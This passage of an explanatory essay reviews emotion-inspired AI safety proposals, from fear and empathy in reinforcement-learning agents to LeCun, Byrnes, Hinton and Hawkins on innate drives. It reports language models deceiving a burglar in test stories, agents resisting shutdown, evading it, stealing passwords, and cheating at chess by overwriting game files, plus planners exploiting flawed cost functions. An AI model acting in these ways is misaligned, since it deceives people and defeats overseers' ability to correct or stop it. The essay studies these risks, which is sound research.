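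Suppose the player is at 0.97 on a hill that ends at 1. The reward for the move is 0.97 in either direction. A DQN that has forgotten the edge might estimate future reward at 30 after a step to the right and 29 after a step to the left, so it would go right. Lipton and colleagues subtract the probability of danger multiplied by λ, which they set to 40 in this game. If that probability is 0.6 on the right and 0.3 on the left, the totals become 0.97 + 30 − 24 = 6.97 and 0.97 + 29 − 12 = 17.97, and the player turns back.

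Fear can also make an agent too timid, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best strategy is in danger with a probability of at most ε, fear lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε at 1%, the limit is 0.005 for the λ of 0.5 that they chose for Atari video games, but 0.4 for the λ of 40 on the hill, which is a weak guarantee.

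On the hill, every agent with fear stopped falling within 14 attempts, while the ordinary DQN kept falling. When the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, some runs failed because the warning came only five moves ahead, too late to save the pole. The researchers therefore extended the danger zone to 20 moves. Fear also helped in three Atari games, though it didn't always make the agent safer. In Asteroids, the agent with fear scored more and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it scored more but lost lives about as often as before, perhaps because it had found a way of playing that earned enough points to make up for the lost lives.

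Lipton and colleagues write that a large negative reward for the catastrophe doesn't solve the problem, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the catastrophe. That makes sense, but they give no figures for the comparison. Showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help either. The fear model probably succeeded because it keeps its record of dangers and gives an early warning, and an engineer could want both features without drawing on biology. The claim held up only in the original setting of simple games.

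The fear model learns about a danger only after the agent has run into it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach fear in advance. Their agent had to walk along a pavement to a goal, and stepping into the road ended the episode without any penalty. They gave a memory network 38 short examples of approaching the road and 38 of harmless movement. Whenever the agent's last three views resembled the dangerous examples closely enough to pass a threshold, the network lowered the agent's reward. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, of up to 150 steps each.

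| Agent | Steps per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 |
| Earlier fear method, single views | 60.8 ± 18.5 | 0.000 |
| Fear, low threshold | 128.7 ± 9.1 | 0.001 |
| Fear, middle threshold | 135.4 ± 10.9 | 0.000 |
| Fear, high threshold | 108.0 ± 6.5 | 0.001 |

With a low or middle threshold, the agent lasted 12% to 18% longer than one without fear, but it almost never reached the goal. Agents that start from an expert's strategy earn a reward of about 0.77 in the same world. The earlier method backfired because it made the agent slightly afraid all the time, and the quickest way to end the fear was to walk into the road. Sanchez and colleagues did not test an agent with an ordinary penalty for stepping into the road, so the main question, whether fear works better than such a penalty, remains open. They advise against using the method in critical infrastructure,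 because a badly set threshold could make an agent take unexpected risks.

### A driver's pulse

People often react to danger before anything has gone wrong. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, tried to use this reaction to train a car. Four people each spent about 20 minutes driving through a simulated maze of walls and ramps with a pulse sensor on one finger. Under stress the body diverts blood away from the fingers, which makes the pulse there smaller. In one recording the pulse began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. McDuff and Kapoor trained a convolutional network to predict the size of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view ahead of the car. They then used its output in the reward for a car that was learning to drive:

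r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, such as the car's speed, r̃ is the predicted pulse, and λ is the weight given to the task reward. With λ at 0.25, a car on an open stretch with a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.9 earns 0.2 + 0.675 = 0.875. Driving faster beside a wall, which a reward for speed alone would favour, gives a task reward of 1 and a predicted pulse of 0.3, so the car earns only 0.25 + 0.225 = 0.475.

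Every car in this study received an ordinary penalty of 10 points when it crashed. Cars that also received the pulse reward learned all three tasks faster than cars without it and became cautious about collisions sooner. The weight given to the pulse reward mattered, because a car trained on that reward alone stayed safe by hardly moving.

McDuff and Kapoor also tested whether the network had merely learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced the pulse with a reward of 1 − e^(−distance), and in the speed task the car trained on the pulse earned more and drove for longer. This is some of the best evidence that a biological signal can beat one designed by an engineer. But the distance reward had the same weight of 0.25 that had worked best for the pulse, and the researchers don't report tuning it separately. The formula also levels off quickly, so if the distance is in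 metres, a car three metres from the wall already earns 0.95 and gains almost nothing by moving further away. A stronger test would compare the pulse with a reward from a network that learned from the same video to predict the time to the next collision.

The driving results came from a model of one driver, whose pulse was the hardest of the four drivers' to predict, although the other models gave similar results. No outside team seems to have repeated the experiment, so the claim that a human stress signal makes learning safer has support only from the original setting.

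### Guilt as a counter

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted armed robots to obey the laws of war. His laboratory first designed an "ethical governor", which blocks any attack that breaks its programmed rules. Arkin and Ulam then added simulated guilt in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), so that a robot would change its behaviour after doing more harm than predicted.

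Before the robot fires, it estimates the damage to civilians and their property. If the real damage is greater, its guilt rises. Each group of weapons has a guilt threshold, and once guilt passes it, the robot can't use those weapons for the rest of the mission, because guilt never falls during a mission. When guilt reaches its maximum, the robot can't fire at all. Suppose the threshold is 3 for missiles and 6 for the gun. An attack that does 2 points of unexpected damage raises guilt from 0 to 2, which disables nothing. A second such attack raises it to 4 and disables the missiles.

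An engineer could write the biological signal as a safety rule that disables missiles after more than three points of unexpected damage, and the robot would behave identically. The signal therefore can't do better than an ordinary rule here. It may still be a good rule, but it acts only after civilians have been harmed, and it needs an accurate damage report.

Arkin and Ulam built a prototype and illustrated it with battlefield examples. They did not compare it with a robot restrained in a different way, and the claim that guilt makes an armed robot safer was never tested. They also expected the method to work in eldercare and to extend to compassion and empathy. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) again argued that moral standards are needed beyond war, in eldercare and for robot nannies. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions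 in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) described the approach of a three-year project on robots that must choose between ethical frameworks when these imply different actions.

### The robot and the cat

For empathy, somebody did compare the emotion with a plain penalty. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built a DQN that follows a version of the golden rule. It imagines changing places with another agent, uses its own experience to estimate how good that position would be, and aims for a weighted average:

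value = β × own value + (1 − β) × value in the other's place

The weight β sets how selfish the agent is, and at 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN. Suppose one route is worth 40 to the robot but 10 in the other's place, while a detour is worth 36 and 30 respectively. With β at 0.5, the two values count equally, so the route scores 25 and the detour 33, and the robot takes the detour.

In one of the simulated worlds that Bussmann and colleagues used, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right injures the other. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in working order. An injured cat leaves the room, and since the cat is the only danger, a selfish robot benefits from injuring it. Robots with lower selfishness injured the cat less often, though they took longer to learn to survive. An ordinary DQN that lost 100 points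 for each injured cat also learned to leave it alone, and Bussmann and colleagues do not claim that empathy worked better than the penalty.

In the other world, a robot and a person collect batteries. The first battery is worth 1 point to its collector, the next 0.9, and so on. The robot shared most equally when β was 0.5. When β was 1, it took too many batteries, and when β was 0.25, it left itself with fewer than the person.

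Empathy could be more useful than a penalty where the designer can't list every harm in advance. A robot that has learned that collisions are bad for it will treat them as bad for a cat too. This fails where the robot and the cat differ. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would be bad for a cat. They also had to program the exchange of places by hand and tell the robot where the cat was even when it was out of sight. This kind of empathy has been shown to reduce harm only in the original setting, with five runs of each method.

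### Sharing another agent's hunger

Some researchers want to base a machine's empathy on its own body. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposed grounding a robot's morality in values that arise from its own physiology. Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others made a stronger case in *Science Robotics* in 2023. They argued that a machine that recognises feelings without sharing them resembles a sociopath, and that to prevent harm, engineers should build machines that are vulnerable themselves and can feel for others.

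Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, put part of this to the test with a simulation based on food sharing in capuchin monkeys. One agent has food, which it can eat or pass to a partner that has no other source. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 10% per step. The episode ends if either stays low for ten steps. As in other homeostatic agents, the reward is the fall in the agent's drive, which is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Coupling adds half of the partner's drive:

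D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. The coupled drive is 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. Passing the food lowers the drive to about 0.08, a reward of 1.47. By not eating, the agent runs a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which reduces its expected reward by about 0.29, so passing the food still gives a net gain. Without coupling, the agent would take that risk for no reward.

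Yoshida and Man trained each kind of agent 20 times. Agents with no coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner's energy was low. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners alive for long periods. Those that could not see the partner's energy handed over food all the time, and those that could were more selective.

The pattern was the same when the agent had to carry food along a corridor and when two agents shared an open field, where an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. The two field agents ran on the same network, so a habit of helping would have benefited both, but they still didn't learn to help without coupling.

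In the 2025 version of the work, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the agent has to infer its partner's hunger from outward signs. Each agent displays an "expression", five numbers that depend on its energy. The agent learns to read its own expressions and applies what it has learned to its partner's. In the corridor, pairs survived for about 300 to 370 steps when the agent could only observe, 2,147 when it was coupled, and as many as 2,812 when it was coupled and could also observe. Coupled pairs survived for 1,125 to 1,628 steps even when the agent decoded expressions with random settings instead of learned ones. The researchers say they need further experiments to understand why.

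Neither version compares coupling with an ordinary reward for helping, but the comparison is unnecessary because the agent's reward is its own fall in drive plus half of its partner's. An engineer would write exactly that formula to reward the agent for feeding its partner. The experiments therefore show that an agent helps when helping earns reward, and that seeing another's need gives it no reason to act.

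*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites these results to support its argument that bodily vulnerability leads to care. But the agents in every condition had to maintain their own energy, and the uncoupled ones still let their partners starve, so vulnerability alone did not produce care in these experiments. The proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues survives because it also calls for empathy, but the empathy produces the care, and the designer has to build it in.

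*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) reports a small independent replication with a hand-built planner that does not learn. In a single choice between eating and passing, the planner switched from eating to passing once the coupling strength reached about 0.91. In a corridor, uncoupled agents never helped, while coupled ones carried food to the partner and handed it over at step 9. Helping left the agent with a final energy of 0.605 instead of 0.745, and the partner with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it the wrong partner's energy, helping stopped.

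Sanyal argues that this is more than a renamed social reward, because the planner's score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. However, the score does include the partner's welfare, as part of the agent's coupled distress. Coupled distress is one of the score's four quantities, with a weight of −0.4, and it includes the partner's distress multiplied by the coupling strength. At a strength of 0.95, each point of the partner's distress directly lowers the score by 0.38.

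In the replication, Sanyal also made living and moving use more energy and changed how much energy food provided. No coupling strength then led to any helping, so the partner got no food under the harshest conditions. The claim that coupling makes agents help held up only in the original setting of tiny worlds with a single partner built much like the agent. The agent could not learn to read people's faces by studying its own, because people are not built like it. An agent that relies on expressions might also relieve its distress by making the partner merely look well fed, an option these experiments did not offer. Metoyer's agents, which could switch off their own needs, mostly failed to learn their task.

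### Treating others as oneself

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on brain scans of unusually altruistic people. Their brain activity when they are in distress and when they see others in distress is more similar than other people's. The researchers, at the company AE Studio, fine-tuned language models to represent themselves and others more similarly. This is a training method rather than an architecture, because it changes a model's weights but not its structure.

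The model reads pairs of sentences about a planned theft. In one sentence the model is the thief and has to suggest a room to itself, and in the other "Bob" is the thief and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The computer records the activity of one layer for each sentence, and training reduces the average squared difference between the two:

loss = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

In the test scenario, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is, and the model's answer counts as deceptive if it names the wrong room. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

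| Model | Before training | With a request to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When asked where Bob would think an object was, Mistral and Gemma were always right and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time. The two larger models lost a little general ability. A workshop version of the paper gives different figures for Mistral (95.2% before training and 15.9% after), which suggests the starting rate depends a good deal on the details of the test.

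Asking the models to be honest changed almost nothing, so it is a weak baseline. Carauleanu and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers to similar stories, which is the closest equivalent here to a plain penalty. The training may also have simply taught the models to name the room with the valuables whoever is asking, since a thief choosing a room for himself would pick that one. When the researchers changed the story to a treasure hunt, Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. The two larger models stopped deceiving him entirely, which is better evidence that they had learned something more general. There seems to be no independent replication.

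Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a small simulated agent that earned reward for luring a colour-blind companion into a trap. After overlap training, the agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though luring was still rewarded. A designer who knew about such a reward could simply remove it, so the method would be most useful where a reward encourages deception by accident. The claim that overlap training reduces deception held up only in the original setting of short invented stories, one small simulated world and language models far weaker than current ones. In the main story, the honest answer tells a burglar where to find the valuables, so a model can pass the honesty test and still do harm.

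## Innate drives proposed for human-level AI

The agents that learned fear or passed food to a hungry partner lived in such small worlds that their designers could write each emotion as a one-line formula. Yann LeCun, Steve Byrnes and Geoffrey Hinton want to do something similar for human-level AI by giving it innate drives, which designers would fix in advance rather than have the AI learn. Jeff Hawkins argues that it is safest to leave such drives out.

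### LeCun's fixed cost

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which sketches a machine with six modules. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to. A cost module gives each state a number, its cost, that the machine tries to keep low. LeCun (2023) calls this number "discomfort" in a set of lecture slides. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

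The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and represents basic needs such as avoiding pain and hunger. LeCun compares it to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion. The critic is trainable and predicts the intrinsic cost that will follow later, so LeCun associates it with emotions that anticipate an outcome, such as fear. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

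Each IC is one fixed term, each TC is one term of the trainable critic, and u and v are weights. To plan, the machine imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the state after each one and adds up the costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the modules are differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total. It adjusts the actions until the total stops falling, carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

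The machine can plan only a short way ahead, so it has a critic that predicts later intrinsic cost. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead, for example, would not predict that its battery will run out in an hour. The critic learns from stored episodes by comparing its prediction for a remembered state with the intrinsic cost that followed. After enough episodes, it predicts a high cost when the battery is low, long before the battery is empty.

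LeCun proposes building AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. These guardrails would be further hard-wired terms. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important, and would add many simpler ones. One example, given in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, is that a robot should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

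Suppose a robot has to carry a knife to the table. It minimizes the time in seconds plus 100 times the predicted probability that the knife will come within reach of a person.

| Plan | Seconds | Predicted probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the kitchen | 5 | 0.40 | 45 |
| Round the far side of the counter | 9 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Wait until the kitchen is empty | 20 | 0 | 20 |

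The guardrail makes the robot go round the counter instead of straight across. The robot still accepts a 5% risk to save 11 seconds, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any single term in a sum. LeCun's wording suggests a stricter version in which a guardrail rules plans out altogether. With a 1% limit on risk, the robot would wait. But if a robot has hundreds of strict limits, there may be no plan that satisfies them all, and its designers would have to decide which limits to relax.

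In LeCun's design, neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, so that the machine's behaviour cannot drift. However, the configurator can modulate that cost for different tasks. If it set the weight of the knife term to zero, the guardrail would remain but have no effect. A safe version would have to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights. Fixing the intrinsic cost permanently would also preserve any mistakes its designers made.

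### A billion dollars for world models

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an early online analysis, took the design seriously partly because LeCun had Meta's resources behind him. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, to build world models. AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems on its website.

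The learned part of the design is the most advanced. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that nobody can predict a video pixel by pixel, because too many details depend on things the camera does not show. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains a network to describe a scene without the unpredictable details and to make its predictions in terms of that description.

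LeCun's colleagues at Meta had already used such a model for planning. In 2025 their V-JEPA 2 system used a robot arm to pick up objects and place them elsewhere, choosing the actions whose predicted result came closest to a picture of the goal. Planning by minimising an objective function therefore works on simple tasks, but the function in those tests measured only the distance from the goal picture and had no term for pain, empathy or the safety of anyone nearby.

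Progress since then is harder to judge. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that work from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed that current models are brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, singles out AMI Labs for its secrecy. That secrecy is awkward for LeCun, who told James Manyika that an unpublished advance does not count as research, "because you can fool yourself".

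Other researchers have trained critics to predict harm. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with separate critics for reward and cost, which learns to avoid actions with a high predicted cost. The agent does not use its world model to plan once it is deployed, and its cost is not a set of innate drives. Nobody appears to have published a test of LeCun's safety claim using a planner with his fixed cost and guardrails. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun remained unworried about extinction in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue.

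### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has spent years studying what the fixed part should contain, a question LeCun's paper covers in a few sentences. His theory, set out in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little at birth but learns over a lifetime to model the world and make plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes. It sends the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue. These signals resemble the reward in reinforcement learning, but there are many more of them and they differ between species. Beavers, for example, may get one for picking up sticks.

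Social instincts are hard for any theory of this kind to explain. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, presumably because the steering subsystem has sent a negative signal. But the concepts of a colleague and of admiration form in the learning subsystem, not the steering subsystem, and the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them.

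Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do. One of his best-developed examples is laughter, which he thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers when there are mild signs of danger, as in tickling, but no serious threat. The Thought Assessor for laughter starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Connections that help it predict laughter are kept, and the others weaken. Eventually it responds to jokes, which the hypothalamus could never recognise by itself, and the steering subsystem can act on its signal. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these assessors. LeCun's critic is simpler, since it predicts only future intrinsic cost.

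Some findings in neuroscience fit the theory. A 2023 study in *Nature* found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have stored detailed instructions. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings support the division into a learner and a teacher, but they do not show how a person comes to care about a stranger. The essay describes the theory as persuasive but "far from validated in its details", and suggests that testing it would take huge brain-mapping projects.

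In essays published in November 2025, Byrnes sketched two human social drives. The first makes people feel good when someone they care about seems happy, and the second makes them feel good when others seem to approve of them. He linked the first to both compassion and dehumanisation, and the second to both respect for social norms and status-seeking. Copying human drives faithfully into an AI would therefore copy some human faults too.

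Byrnes thinks developers will eventually build AI with a learner and a teacher, and he wants to know before then which innate circuits would give it kind motives. He does not offer a finished design. His theory will matter much less if large language models turn out to be enough for human-level AI, as many researchers expect. No agent with the social circuits he describes seems to exist, and the idea that these circuits would make a machine safer has never been tested.

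### Writing the drive down

In his paper, LeCun suggests that a machine should find people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to program this, and has worked through the most obvious attempt. Developers would ask people to watch video from a robot's cameras and score how happy or pained the people in each frame look. They would then train a network to predict the scores, freeze it, and install it in the robot's intrinsic cost.

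This network might give an excellent score to people strapped into beds on heroin drips who keep thanking the machine. It might also give a good score to a film of smiling faces, or to one with strange textures that no human viewer would call happy. The second film would be an adversarial example, like the noise that made an image classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave. The machine's own planner could find such examples without an outside attacker, because it searches for whatever has the lowest cost. A contributor to *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, similarly expects that making human pain a cost would lead directly to catastrophe in a sufficiently advanced system. Permanent anaesthesia, for example, would reduce human pain to zero.

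LeCun's answer is to add many simple guardrails, which are much easier to write because sensors can measure an arm's speed and its distance from a person. They would probably make a household robot safer. But a list of rules covers only the harms someone thought of, and empathy was supposed to cover the rest. The agents that shared another's hunger do not solve this problem, because their designers could read the partner's hunger from the simulation and put it in the formula.

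The cost module could instead read the world model's description of a scene, which might contain a clean signal for "person in pain" that odd textures would be less likely to trigger. But the world model keeps learning, so the signal that represented pain last month may represent something slightly different today, and a fixed cost cannot adjust to the change. The same problem arises in explaining how genes could produce shame. Thought Assessors would solve it by continually relearning the connection, but then an essential part of the drive would be learned and would lack the permanence that LeCun wanted.

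### Errors in the learned parts

Even a perfectly written drive depends on the machine's predictions. Suppose the robot's world model mistakes the only person in the kitchen for a coat on a chair and puts the probability for the direct route at 0.02 instead of 0.40. The guardrail works as designed, but the wrong probability lowers the cost of that route from 45 to 7, and the robot carries the knife straight past the person.

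Searching for the plan with the lowest estimated cost makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose all the available plans have the same true cost, and the machine's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the machine compares ten plans, the true cost of the one it picks will on average be about 1.5 higher than its estimate. With a thousand plans the gap is about 3.2, and with a million it is about 4.9. A more powerful planner is therefore more likely to choose a plan whose cost the machine has badly underestimated. Real errors can also be much larger for plans unlike anything in the machine's experience, and a machine with human-level abilities could think of many such plans.

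LeCun told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. A cautious planner could use this ability to avoid plans with uncertain results, but LeCun wants it for curiosity. He describes curiosity as trying an action because its outcome is uncertain, then correcting the model, as eight-month-old babies do when they throw their toys off a highchair. A designer who builds in both caution and curiosity has to decide which takes priority, especially when an experiment could be dangerous, such as one with a kitchen knife.

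Replanning after each action also helps, because the machine can detect a mistake and change course. But as Ashby pointed out about the homeostat, learning from errors fails when the first error is fatal. Another weakness is that the critic learned from costs the machine has already experienced, so its estimates for new situations are only guesses.

Byrnes argues that some of LeCun's suggested drives would be dangerous even if every prediction were right. Hunger and pain would give the machine a reason to protect itself and therefore to resist interference, and curiosity would give it a reason to get around people who keep it on dull work. LeCun could leave out hunger and pain, but the machine may need curiosity to learn at all. He could also rely on the guardrails to outweigh the drives, but he has not shown that they would.

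### Hinton's maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed that developers build maternal instincts into AI. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He does not think people can keep such agents in check by dominating them. The only case he knows in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", which he attributes to the mother's instincts.

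LeCun called Hinton's proposal to give AI a maternal instinct a simplified version of his own, but the two proposals differ over obedience. One of LeCun's two main guardrails is submission to humans, whereas Hinton told CNN that trying to make AI submit was misguided, according to an essay published by illuminem. A mother cares for her baby without obeying it, and will take scissors away from it even if it objects. A machine with this instinct might overrule people for their own good, which LeCun's guardrail would forbid.

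Hinton returned to the subject on 26 February 2026, when he testified to a committee of the Canadian Senate (Senate of Canada, 2026). Senator Katherine Hay asked how the government might encourage maternal instincts in AI, and whether that was even possible. Hinton replied, "We don't even know if it is possible." He contrasted the problem with climate change, which people know how to prevent, and guessed that at most 1% of AI researchers were working on it. He later told the chair, Rosemary Moodie, that since people are building these machines, they should build in maternal instincts "if we can figure out how to do that". He added that Bengio has a quite different suggestion and that governments should fund many kinds of research.

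Hinton gave the senators a research direction but no mechanism, and no working system seems to be based on his idea. No one has tested the claim that maternal instincts would keep a more intelligent machine safe.

LeCun also told the committee that people can easily undo the training that stops chatbots from saying inappropriate things, particularly when a company releases the model's weights. An instinct added by training would presumably be just as easy to remove. LeCun prefers systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", but a separate cost module might be even easier to remove, because anyone who has the code can delete it. This is a problem for his plan because he strongly supports open-source AI.

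Hinton said in Las Vegas that most machines with a caring instinct would choose to keep it, because they would not want people to die. This is reasonable, since an agent that cares about something has a reason to go on caring about it. But the same reasoning applies to a slightly flawed instinct. A machine that cared only about keeping people alive, and not about their freedom, would resist correction just as firmly.

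Maternal care is also partial, and it sometimes fails. Mothers generally favour their own children over other people's, and in some species they abandon or kill their young when food is short. Some human mothers neglect or harm their children. An AI that treated one family, company or country as its baby could be dangerous to everyone else. Hinton's supporters can reply that engineers could leave out these faults and extend the care to everyone. That would be a better instinct, but it would have no evolutionary track record, since no animal has ever cared for eight billion strangers with conflicting interests.

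The philosopher Paul Thagard raises a different objection, that computers lack the physiology of care. Maternal behaviour in mammals depends on hormones such as oxytocin and on brain circuits that those hormones prepare before birth, and machines have neither. The objection is strong against the claim that a machine would feel love, but weaker against the narrower claim that it would act protectively. Yoshida and Man's agents fed their partners even though they had only a number in place of hormones. Thagard's point still weakens Hinton's analogy, because if babies can control their mothers only through a bodily mechanism that machines will not have, the example of mothers is not much evidence about machines.

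### Hawkins's cortex without drives

Hawkins, an engineer who founded the brain-research company Numenta, would avoid these difficulties by giving the AI no drives. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects and in effect votes on what the person is perceiving. He attributes fear, hunger and ambition to older parts of the brain. In his view, a machine that copied only the neocortex would understand the world without wanting anything, so it would not try to dominate people unless somebody gave it a reason to.

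LeCun largely agrees about dominance, and he also does not think that intelligence by itself produces a wish to rule. *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, by Harrison Dupré, describes a series of posts in which LeCun attributed dominance and submission to human hard-wiring. He also pointed out that political and business leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves.

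The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, has built an open-source system called Monty on Hawkins's principles. Monty recognises an object by moving a sensor over it, much as a person might identify a cup by touch. In tests published in 2025, it learned 77 everyday objects and determined their orientation. The tests measured how well and how quickly it learned. Monty had no opportunity to gain power or resist anyone, so its good behaviour is not evidence of safety, and Hawkins's claim was never tested.

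An obvious objection to building a machine without drives is that it would still need goals to be useful. Even Monty has a goal. When it cannot tell which of two objects it is sensing, it moves its sensor to a place that would distinguish them. The essay in Asterisk argues that any brain-like AI would need at least a simple steering subsystem. Hawkins accepts that a useful machine needs goals, and says that its designers would supply them.

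But a goal alone may produce the behaviour that Hinton fears. A machine sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it after being switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it does not fear death. Hawkins replies in his book that such a disaster requires two unlikely things. The machine would have to ignore people's later requests and have enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it.

The first of these no longer looks so unlikely, because AI systems have misbehaved without anyone giving them drives such as hunger or ambition. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs AI Governance and Safety Canada, spoke after Hinton at the Senate committee and described AI agents that had stolen passwords and evaded shutdown while pursuing often mundane goals. Rogelberg mentions a 2025 study in which AI models cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files.

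Hawkins could fairly answthat such agents run on language models, which may have absorbed human motives from the human-written text they learned from. A machine that learned only by touching cups would not have absorbed them. The incidents therefore do not refute his claim about a copied cortex, but they show that leaving out innate drives is not enough to make every kind of AI safe.

### An experiment to separate LeCun from Hawkins

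In his paper, LeCun predicts that autonomous machines will inevitably have an equivalent of emotions, because a cost function determines everything they do. Hawkins expects a machine with a copied cortex to have no emotions. This disagreement is partly about terminology, since a goal supplied by a designer is also a kind of cost function. But they also disagree about whether a machine becomes safe by having the right drives or by having none.

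An experiment could test the two views against each other by giving four agents the same world model, planner and job, such as keeping a simulated warehouse stocked. People would sometimes walk through the warehouse, change the order or press a stop button. The agents could hoard batteries or block the button, but would not be rewarded for either. They would differ only in whether their cost functions included self-maintenance (pain and hunger), guardrails, both or neither. Neither LeCun nor Hawkins has proposed this test, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments.

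| Costs in addition to the job | What Hawkins should expect | What LeCun should expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hoarding, and the button works | Harm to people who are in the way |
| Self-maintenance | Hoarding and resistance | Unsafe without guardrails |
| Guardrails | Little change in hoarding or resistance | Safe |
| Both | Drives and guardrails in conflict | Safe |

The first and last rows matter most. The result would favour Hawkins if the agent with only a job left the button alone while the agent with both sets of costs found ways round its guardrails. It would favour LeCun if the agent with only a job blocked the button and the agent with both sets of costs did not.

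Hinton and LeCun could also both be wrong. Blocking a button helps an agent only if it can foresee someone pressing it, so the researchers should repeat the test with planners that look increasingly far ahead. If the agent with only a job began blocking the button once it could plan far enough, Hinton would be right that control is a natural subgoal. If the agents with guardrails also did, LeCun's guardrails would have failed with a better planner. The researchers should also include objects and people unlike any in the training data, to find out how often the world model gives the guardrails a wrong prediction.

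Researchers could run this experiment with today's simulated worlds and learned world models, but nobody appears to have done so. A failure would be more informative than a success, because a guardrail that held in the test might still fail against a more capable planner, which would have more ways to get round it.

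## How to test a new proposal, with an example from 2026

Many new proposals for safer AI, like Hinton's before them, come with an argument but no experiment. Readers can still learn a good deal about a proposal by asking six questions, most of which would have exposed a weakness in an earlier proposal. A paper from May 2026 is a good example because it describes its design in enough detail to check.

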